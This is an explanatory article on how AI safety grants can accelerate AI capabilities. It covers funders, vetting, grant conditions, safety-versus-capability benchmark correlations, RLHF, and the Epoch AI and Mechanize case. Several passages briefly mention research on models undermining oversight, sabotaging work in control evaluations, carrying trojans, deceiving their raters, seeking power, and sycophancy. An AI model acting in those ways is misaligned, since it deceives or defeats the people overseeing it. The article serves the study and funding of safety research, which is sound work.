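# Vetting and grant conditions to limit grantees' contribution to AI capabilities

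## How can an AI safety grant end up speeding up AI development?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Private foundations, governments and AI companies fund much of it through grants. Some recipients have gone on to make AI systems more capable, or to found companies that do. A funder that wants to prevent this can use vetting, meaning the checks it makes on a project, person or organisation before deciding on a grant. It can also attach grant conditions, which are duties or limits that the grantee accepts in exchange for the money.

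### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder and spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the open grantmaking platform Manifund, gives a figure of $409 million for 2025, the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The total depends on what counts as AI safety.

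The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. About $29 million of that went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor in 2026, and Manifund puts that year's main round at $63.13 million.

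The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller but mattered to individuals and new projects. By Manifund's figures, it gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026. One of its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the grants he found most exciting, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had created the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has taken over much of its scope.

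The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made eight institutional grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and awarded others through separate calls for proposals. The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, also pay for some safety research. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of the Alignment Project money came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also back the $10 million fund described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

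### Capabilities, acceleration and externalities

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably they do it. Acceleration means making more capable systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. A capabilities externality is an advance in general AI capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect.

The last term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to assess the risks of their own work. In their example, a researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure, such as detecting unusual inputs. The researcher might produce model B, which scores higher on safety but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher on safety and is also better at reasoning and ordinary tasks. Model C's improvement in reasoning and ordinary tasks is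 the externality. Whether C is safer overall is unclear, because a more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes but may also do more damage when it fails or someone misuses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report both safety and capability scores.

An externality does not always speed up AI development. If a grantee publishes a training method that a developer would have found on its own three months later, the grant has made the method available three months early. But if the developer is waiting for chips rather than methods, the finished system may arrive no sooner. Any estimate of acceleration rests on a guess about what the developer would have done without the grant, because nobody can observe that.

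### From the grant to the developer

Most of the ways a safety grant can speed up AI do not require the money to reach a developer. The most obvious is publication. A grantee publishes a method for making models follow people's wishes more closely, and developers adopt it because customers like models that do what they ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has in the words of *A Genealogy of AI Safety* "won and dissolved into mainstream ML" (machine learning). Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that because users prefer smarter models, training a model on users' preferences can amount to making it more intelligent. Researchers in the area know about this risk. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, acknowledges in its risk sheet that further progress may make state-of-the-art systems more capable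 and so hasten the danger.

Some funders require grantees to publish their work. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, ran a call for AI safety and science projects that closed in October 2026. According to Manifund, grantees had to open-source everything they produced. Such a rule benefits every AI developer as well as other safety researchers.

Benchmarks and data can speed up development in a similar way. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend good benchmarks to safety researchers because they make a goal concrete and draw many people to it. A benchmark of general capabilities does the same for a developer's engineers by giving them a score to raise, and the material behind it may serve as training data. Coefficient Giving reports a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a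 research institute that tracks AI progress and is expanding its benchmarking and data work. Governments and the public need such measurements to know how fast the field is moving, but a funder probably cannot pay for public measurements and keep developers from learning anything from them.

A safety grant can also speed up AI development by training people who later join AI companies. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, and one of its programmes pays people to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Someone who learns to train and probe large models on such a grant acquires skills that frontier AI companies want. The Future of Life Institute asks its Buterin fellows, who are doctoral students, to confirm that they know its assessment of moving to certain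 companies, even to a safety team. How much such a move speeds up AI depends on what the person does there and on whether the company would have hired somebody equally good. Grants can also draw people out of these companies, and a funder that counts the people it loses to them should probably count these people too. Coefficient's Project Tailwind looks for founders of new safety organisations, and its staff think that many people now at frontier AI companies would do more good by founding one.

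Former grantees may start companies, as three former Epoch AI staff did in 2025 with Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces and training data for automating jobs. A company can raise outside capital and hire, so a small grant may lead to something far larger than the funder intended. Funders have also begun to invest directly in companies. Coefficient said in October 2026 that it expects to make several investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity firms. By default it will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms that its policy grants might affect. This removes one motive for Coefficient to favour fast growth, but it doesn't limit what the firms build with the capital.

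Finally, a grant improves its recipient's reputation. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave the company a leading safety funder's approval as well as money, and that approval might encourage an engineer who worries about AI to apply for a job there. One commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient, wrote that the grant looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". This is one person's opinion, and it does not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the endorsement. Nobody seems to have a good way to measure the effect of the endorsement.

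### When a funder can act

The table matches each route to the tools a funder has at each stage. Among these tools, a use restriction limits how the money, or the research results it paid for, may be used. A post-grant condition covers what a person does after the funded work has ended. A governance right is a formal say in the grantee's decisions, such as a board seat or a veto. A clawback clause lets the funder recover money already paid if the grantee breaks a condition.

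| Route | Before the grant | In the agreement | During the work | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Screen the project | Use restriction; terms on publication | Review results before release | Almost nothing, once the work is public |
| Benchmarks and data | Ask who will have access | Use restriction; limits on licensing | Check access and contracts | Licence terms that remain in force |
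| People who change employer | Ask about views and plans | Post-grant condition | Keep in contact | Enforce the condition; refuse new grants |
| New companies | Ask about views and plans | Post-grant condition; clawback; governance right if the funder backs the company | Use the board seat or veto | Rights that outlast the grant |
| Reputation | Decline to fund | Limits on how the grantee advertises the grant | Withhold further payments | Public criticism |

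A funder has the most freedom before it makes a grant, when it can still say no, but it may have little time to decide. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, and the organisation approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. In 2026, by contrast, SFF invited nine outside organisations onto an advisory panel and asked them about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and bad effects was disputed. Manifund says the panel's opinions are not binding.

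The grant agreement is the next opportunity to limit how the money is used, but many funders make little use of it. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, while a restricted grant covers only a stated purpose. Almost every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is general support, either of an organisation or of a named project within one. The two general support grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* were the largest of the eight, and by Manifund's figures they made up $4.25 million of the $7.08 million total. The other six pay for particular projects.

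While the work is going on, a funder's main leverage is the money it has not yet paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to an individual researcher over public statements it found objectionable. The donors refused to pay the remainder, but an earlier advance had already gone out. The process would be the same if a grantee turned to capabilities work instead.

After the last payment, the funder can rely on any terms of the agreement that remain in force and on the grantee's wish for another grant. The people who knew the grantee may also have left by then. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, stepped back in 2026.

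### Is acceleration harmful?

All of this assumes that a funder wants to avoid acceleration, and not everyone in the field does.

The best reason to avoid speeding up AI development is that safety work takes time, which money cannot fully replace. Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, that the world is not ready, and that organisations need calendar time to hire and make plans. If that is right, a grant that brings powerful systems forward by a month removes a month of preparation that a larger grant next year may not make up for. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that a great many people already work on general capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that work to them and use the results later.

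People who welcome faster AI argue that delay does harm. If AI will help cure diseases and make people much richer, then with each year of delay, some people will die before they can benefit. The founders of Mechanize describe the prospect of this kind of abundance. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund describes the funder's broader AI portfolio as directed more at beneficial uses and at accelerating capabilities. Even the Future of Life Institute, which opposes the industry's race, says in *Fellowships* that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to gain wisdom faster in how to handle it.

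Another safety argument for accelerating AI development is that a careful team should build powerful AI before a careless one does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep the necessary lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

Much of the disagreement is over how likely a catastrophe is and how much an extra year of preparation would reduce that likelihood, and nobody knows either well. Someone who thinks both are high will accept a long delay, while someone who thinks either is close to zero will see mostly the downsides of delay.

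Another objection is that "capabilities" is too broad a word to guide a grant. The risk sheet in *The Expertise Problem* includes questions about whether the work helps with prediction, efficiency, helpfulness, reasoning, planning, optimisation or carrying out clear instructions, among other things. Little machine learning research would avoid every item on that list. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. It also found that it was difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent. On this view, a funder that refuses to support capabilities work must either turn away a good deal of useful safety research or decide case by case on instinct.

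Those who want to keep the distinction can cite the same study, which aims to define safety research as goals that can be measured separately from general progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika also show that researchers can improve the detection of unusual inputs without much gain in general capabilities. These replies work best for research whose results can be scored. They help less when a funder is deciding on a fellowship or on general support for a new organisation, because there is no model to test yet.

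## Can a funder tell from a proposal whether research will advance capabilities?

A research proposal describes a goal and a method but has no results to assess. Reviewers can usually recognise a project that would improve safety only by making models better in general. They find it much harder to predict whether a real safety method will also help developers build more capable systems. Funders' written rules mostly cover the first kind of project.

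### What the written rules exclude

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on the safety of systems with machine learning components, had an unusually explicit rule against funding any project that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gave "accuracy on standard tasks" as an example of such a metric. The NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and planned to spend $20 million over two years.

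Under this rule, a team could not win a grant to make a medical image classifier safer if its only plan was to reduce mistakes by training the classifier on more scans. A team could apply for a grant to build a tool that flags scans unlike any in the classifier's training data, even if the same technique also made the classifier more accurate.

The wording is therefore narrower than a ban on capabilities externalities. It excludes projects that make a system safer only by making it more competent on standard tests. It probably allows projects that improve a model's awareness of its own situation or produce tools for understanding how a model works, even if those tools turn out to be more useful for improving models than for controlling them. A full ban would cover such projects, but reviewers would then have to forecast how others will use the results.

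NSF also returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four sections: the system's components, a rationale, a safety plan and a validation plan. Applicants had to explain in plain language what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would check it. NSF did not ask them to estimate the project's effect on general capabilities in any of the four sections.

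Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, relied more on the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with stars and topics that would face a high bar with daggers. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), set eligibility criteria for each area. Applicants who wanted to study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, had to look for "competent violations", in which the model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. Hallucinations and misunderstandings did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected them to go away as models became more capable. This keeps money away from problems that general progress will solve anyway, but it does not limit what else a solution can be used for.

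Such a limit would be hard to write. One of the 21 areas was techniques for training a language model that is very weak when it has to answer in a single pass but much stronger when it reasons at length in writing. Open Philanthropy thought that small models that do more of their reasoning in ordinary language could be safer. A rule against improving reasoning would have excluded this work, even though Open Philanthropy wanted to fund it.

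The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) also set limits by subject in its call for doctoral fellows. It funds work on problems involving several agents and generally does not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It is also much less likely to see a large benefit in work on agents that all have the same objective. This second limit probably steers money away from the research most useful to a company that wants its own AI agents to work well as a team. But agents with different objectives have to negotiate and plan, and a developer could sell a system that does this well.

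The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they weighed the good they expected from each grant against the harm it might do by advancing AI capabilities, though they disagreed about how much weight to give that harm. One of them conceded that a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding this harm could avoid it better than the fund. The managers had not kept a good record of which past grants did harm, so they had little to check their judgement against.

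### Improving safety relative to capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed testing whether a new safety method improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A researcher measures how much the method improves a safety metric, such as the detection of unusual inputs. The researcher also measures its effect on things that tend to go along with general capabilities, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. A method can pass even if it also advances capabilities, as long as the balance improves. For more cautious researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a stricter standard, under which the method should have almost no effect on general capabilities.

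A method can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose it raises a model's safety score from 40 to 80 and its capability score from 50 to 60. The ratio of safety to capability rises from 0.8 to about 1.3, so the method improves the balance, but it fails the stricter standard because it also makes the model more capable. A funder mainly worried about acceleration should probably use the stricter standard, while one that cares about total risk might accept the capability gain in return for the safety gain.

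A ratio of this kind can't be taken literally, because safety and capability have no common unit. A more sensible question is whether a method improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. A researcher can check this by plotting the safety and capability scores of existing models, drawing the trend, and seeing whether the new method lies above it. For example, more accurate image models tend to be better at detecting anomalies (unusual inputs), and Hendrycks and Mazeika used such a plot to show that some methods detect them better than the trend would predict.

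The test works for finished research. To use it on a proposal, a funder has to know in advance which safety properties improve as models become more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika think some of this can be worked out by reasoning. Making a model more truthful, for instance, can mean making it more accurate, more honest or better calibrated (its stated confidence more closely matches how often it is right). Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend working on honesty and calibration instead.

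### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* replaced this kind of reasoning with measurement. Its main analysis covered 26 chat models and went as follows:

1. Collect every model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Arrange them in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
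2. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The capabilities score of model *i* is its own weighted sum, (B·PC₁)ᵢ.
3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, and orient the scores so that higher always means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rankings: it is 100% if the most capable models are also the safest, in exactly the same order, and −100% if the order is reversed.

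A single capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In the examples the researchers list, it ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treat any correlation below 40% as low. The table gives some of the 2024 results.

| Safety goal | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
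|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |
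| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. The researchers conclude that safety researchers can often leave the problems these benchmarks measure to ordinary progress. A strongly negative correlation means that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is true almost by definition for WMDP, since a model loses points for knowing more about biology, chemistry and hacking. The negative correlation for sycophancy is a real finding, and a good reason to fund work on the problem.

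The results also show why a reviewer should not rely on the name of a research area. People make similar arguments for all research on resistance to adversaries, but its benchmarks differ in how they relate to capabilities. Scores on ANLI, an older collection of deliberately tricky language questions, had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation. NSF excluded all research on securing systems against adversaries from its programme, including the kind of work that *Safetywashing* found to be separate from capabilities.

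Even for calibration, the correlation with accuracy depended on the formula used. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it combines calibration with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A reviewer who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to favour calibration could still have funded a project whose chosen score mostly tracks accuracy.

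These correlations describe benchmarks, but a funder has to judge projects. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, but a method that improves the score doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. For example, the Brier score is a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy changes little. The researchers reply that norms such as holding the model constant have been weak in practice, and that follow-up work has returned to metrics that anyone can improve by using a bigger model. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a weaker reason to turn down an applicant who has promised to hold the model constant.

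The method also needs a benchmark. *Safetywashing* left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model, also called backdoors) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call starred its favourite topics, including trojans and practical uses of interpretability, so a reviewer there had no correlation to look up for either of these two.

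### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies make the capability half of the test look fairly solid and the safety half less so. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did, which supports using one general capabilities score. But safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. One widely reported bias measure, accuracy on the BBQ test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. *Safetywashing* had found the same problem with part of BBQ two years earlier.

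*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Anyone who wants to improve "safety relative to capabilities" therefore has to specify which part of safety they mean, since a method may improve one part without improving another.

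For the behaviour of AI agents, the link between safety and capabilities can be weak. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models engage in dangerous behaviour, and its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, which it used as a measure of capability. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena, which the table above lists as a benchmark of alignment because another study used it to measure safety. Both studies had sensible reasons for their choice.

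Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the same benchmark can correlate strongly or weakly with general capability, depending on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides which were unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when the researchers gave equal weight to correct decisions on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly judged a safe record to be safe.

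That low figure was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18. Their study is a preprint on models from 2024 and 2025, and they call its analyses exploratory, but the problem of small samples applies to *Safetywashing* too, since its panel of 26 models is not much larger. A funder could reasonably use a published correlation to question an applicant, but it would be unwise to reject a proposal on that number alone.

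### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case for any such test. People choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. They were motivated partly by safety, because people often cannot write down what they want as a formula, and a system that pursues a badly written formula may do harm. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

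A reviewer in 2017 would have seen a real safety problem and a plausible way to work on it. The proposal would also have met the rule NSF later adopted, since its benefit did not come mainly from higher accuracy on standard tasks. The reviewer could hardly have foreseen that the work would contribute to a mass-market chatbot.

Even when results are available, whether research appears to have advanced capabilities depends on how capability is measured. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training also slightly lowered the model's scores on some standard language benchmarks, until OpenAI adjusted the procedure. The method did well on the second step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, which looks at such benchmarks, because the model followed people's wishes better and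 gained little in general capability. But the same training also made the product far more useful to customers.

*Safetywashing* supports a more sceptical view. Scores for answers that people prefer rose with capabilities (a 64.2% correlation on MT-Bench) even among base models, which have not been trained on human preferences, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. Much of what developers report as better alignment with human preferences may therefore come simply from greater capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers could avoid most of the effect on capabilities by teaching models lasting human values, such as the worth of friendship or knowledge, instead of people's preferences about tasks. That would change the subject of the published experiments, but a developer could still apply the same training procedure to customers' preferences, so the protection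 seems limited.

Defenders of the research say that human feedback mainly improves how well people can direct a system, rather than what it can do, and that people will need to be able to direct any safe system. They also argue that it had little effect on when language models became usable, because developers had strong commercial reasons to make them usable and other ways to do it, such as training on written examples of good answers. They add that safety researchers needed a working version in order to study its failures. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included research on whether models learn to trick the people who rate them, which is hard to study without models trained on ratings.

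The argument about timing is the most important of these and the hardest to check. It is convincing for a single grant, since one more paper on human feedback probably made little difference to a company with its own research team. It is less convincing for research on human feedback as a whole, because the success of ChatGPT drew money and talent into AI, and even a delay of several months might have mattered. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund thought nearly all the capability advances by people in the AI safety community came from direct work on capabilities, with applied research on human feedback the one exception. If so, screening proposals for side effects addresses the smaller part of the problem.

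### Benchmarks that could become training tasks

Tests of dangerous capabilities pose a more recent problem. Governments and companies increasingly tie safety measures to what a model can do, so they need reliable tests. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations called for harder benchmarks for AI agents in areas such as hacking, undermining human oversight, and AI research. Such tests have been useful. The UK and US AI safety institutes used two benchmarks from an earlier call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to examine models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

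A good benchmark can also be good training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from an automatic score, so developers want realistic tasks that a computer can grade. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that mirror the work of human professionals, though it accepted other designs if applicants could justify them. It also preferred fine-grained or continuous scores to pass-or-fail grading, and it favored tasks that give the model feedback along the way. These features make a benchmark more informative but would also make it easier to train on. A developer could use a benchmark that tests AI research skills to train a model that speeds up AI research, which is one of the dangers the benchmark is meant to detect.

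Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is little help with a proposal for a new benchmark. A benchmark does not change any model, so finishing one does not in itself improve safety or capabilities. Its effects depend on who uses it and how.

Open Philanthropy's criteria reduced the risk somewhat. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of the general skills that lead up to them, such as ordinary programming. It also wanted grantees to keep some test problems private. This stops a developer from training on the exact questions, but an engineer can write similar ones once the design is public. It also doesn't help if the developer gets a copy of the private problems. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it reported that its o3 model scored 25%. Limits on publication and licensing might reduce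 the risk further.

Control evaluations, another starred topic, raise the same concern. In these, one team uses AI models to get work done while another team makes the models try to sabotage it. The tasks have to resemble economically valuable work, or the results would have little bearing on real use. A large collection of such tasks could therefore be useful to a developer with no interest in sabotage.

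### Whether reviewers can apply the test

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. For small grants, some further information and a short video call were likely to be enough for a decision. A 300-word summary is too short to show how much a project would advance capabilities, and applicants have a reason to describe their work favourably. *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the causes of mislabelled research, because researchers may present capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders.

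A reviewer can still ask which safety metric the project will try to improve, which capability metrics it will report alongside, and whether it will compare methods on the same model. Open Philanthropy came close to this in one of its suggestions for jailbreak research. It hoped that new evaluations would measure both how well a model avoids competent violations and how much general capability it loses by doing so. The same measurements would also show any capability gain.

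Critics say that the largest AI safety funders lack even basic procedures for assessing whether research will advance capabilities, because they judge most applications informally, without a written scoring rubric. They argue that a grantmaker may therefore favour whatever feels familiar without the applicant or the funder being able to tell. In many public grant programmes, reviewers award a stated number of points for each criterion, and applicants can see the criteria in advance.

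The criticism is partly right. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, some of them very detailed, and the list in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* includes project risks along with track record, cost-effectiveness and other factors. But the list has no rubric for weighing these factors, so an applicant cannot tell from it how much expected benefit would outweigh a given risk of acceleration. The critics mainly have AI policy grants in mind, where capabilities externalities are usually a minor issue.

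For technical research, a rubric would make reviewers consider externalities every time and write down their reasons. The funder could later compare their scores with what happened. The rubric would not improve forecasts at first. With so few outcomes on record, a funder would have to guess how many points to give the risk, and a precise total could hide that guess. A short set of required questions with written answers would provide most of the benefit.

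### Which proposals the test sorts well

The test works best when a project changes a model and both effects are easy to measure. In unlearning, for example, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, so thoroughly that even someone with full access to the model cannot recover it. If they succeed, the model loses a capability, and standard benchmarks show whether anything else has changed. Defences against jailbreaks and narrow measures of calibration error are also fairly safe choices. A reviewer can confidently reject a plan to reduce errors by training a larger model.

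It is harder to judge whether research advances capabilities when it aims to make safety methods less damaging to a model's performance. Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that made it misbehave, partly because this training degrades general capabilities. A better method would leave the model more capable than adversarial training does, but no more capable than it was before any safety training. Whether a reviewer counts this as a capabilities externality depends on whether they compare the model with an adversarially trained one or with the original. Hendrycks and Mazeika would welcome such work, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety feature that does little harm to performance. A funder that wants to slow AI down might worry that such features will let companies release powerful models sooner.

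The test works poorly when the effect comes from what other people do later. This includes capability benchmarks, general training methods such as human feedback, and interpretability tools that might help engineers find and fix the causes of a model's failures. It also includes theoretical work, fellowships and support for new organisations, where there may be no model to measure. For these grants, the funder has to judge who is likely to use the results and what the applicant will do with the skills and freedom the money provides.

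## Do an applicant's views predict what the applicant will do later?

A funder that has to judge people instead of projects can find out what applicants think about AI risk and faster AI development, and turn down those who seem likely to work on capabilities later. Views predict behaviour to some extent, especially when the funder asks about a specific action. But if only a few grants in a hundred speed up AI development, even a good screen will reject several harmless applicants for every harmful one it catches.

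### How a funder can screen views

Grantmakers can most easily start with what an applicant has said in public. Blog posts, podcasts and social media show what applicants argued when they weren't seeking a grant, but many young applicants have published nothing and older posts may be out of date. References can fill some of the gaps. A former colleague may know that an applicant often talks about starting a company, or once left a job over a disagreement about safety.

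In an interview, the funder can also ask what applicants would do if, in two years, they decided AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Would they finish the project? Would they join a frontier AI company, or start a business that sells to one? Would they tell the funder first? An honest applicant may not know, but the answer at least shows whether they have thought about it, and both sides can refer back to it later.

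The format of the interview matters too. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022) compared methods of choosing employees. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, had an estimated correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These numbers don't transfer directly, because doing a job well is different from choosing a job several years later. They are still a good reason to write the questions down in advance, which a funder that relies on a short, informal call may not do.

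### Why a screen can miss someone

Sometimes a funder asks applicants only about their project and assumes that people who apply for safety money share its worries. This is the easiest mistake to fix, at least for individual applicants. It is harder to fix for an organisation, because the funder may talk only to the director, while the people who later cause concern may be other employees or people who had not yet joined.

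Some applicants answer truthfully and later change their minds. AI is developing quickly, and safety grants often pay people to study evidence that might change their views. No question asked before the grant can rule this out. The funder can ask again at each renewal or make shorter grants, but shorter grants make it harder for an organisation to hire and plan.

Someone's views can also stay the same and lead to something the funder did not expect. One person who thinks AI could kill everyone may campaign for a pause, while another with the same belief may found an AI company, hoping that a careful team will build powerful AI first. A screen that measures only how worried people are would give both the same score. To tell them apart, the funder has to ask what they think should be done about the risk and what they would be willing to do themselves.

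### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The best-known case in AI safety funding involves Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2022. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quotes its stated aim to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast AI's effects on the economy and society. Epoch collected data on the computing power, training data and algorithms behind AI models to estimate how fast the technology would advance. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million in general support in 2022 and about $6.9 million in 2023, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

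Epoch's job was therefore to understand AI progress, not to slow it down. Some outsiders never thought of it as a safety organisation. But it had looked for donors and staff in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many members of that movement worry about AI, and some assumed that Epoch's staff did too.

Several did not, and said so in public. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, was well known for disputing the usual arguments about AI risk. One listener said that he and his colleague Ege Erdil came close to mocking those arguments in a long debate they recorded. In January 2025, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote on social media that slowing AI development would be a mistake.

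In April 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's co-founders, announced Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett had already left Epoch, as Dyos reports, and the other two planned to stay about another month. Epoch shared the announcement and wished them well. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capabilities work.

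Sevilla stayed at Epoch and explained his position in the debate that followed. He had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance he now supported faster development, partly because he wanted his older relatives to live long enough to benefit. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he worried that AI might concentrate power in a few hands or gradually leave people with little influence. He said that he had tried to be open about his views, but that he changed his mind often and it took time to tell everyone. He also stressed that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that his own were not the organisation's.

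### What Mechanize does in 2026

Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to the leading AI developers. An environment is a simulated piece of work, such as a large software project in which a model has to add a feature or find a bug. The environment grades the result, and the developer trains the model on the grades. Mechanize does not train models itself. It began with software engineering, but its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work.

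The company also builds tests. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes one from May 2026 that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance games console from scratch. Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026.

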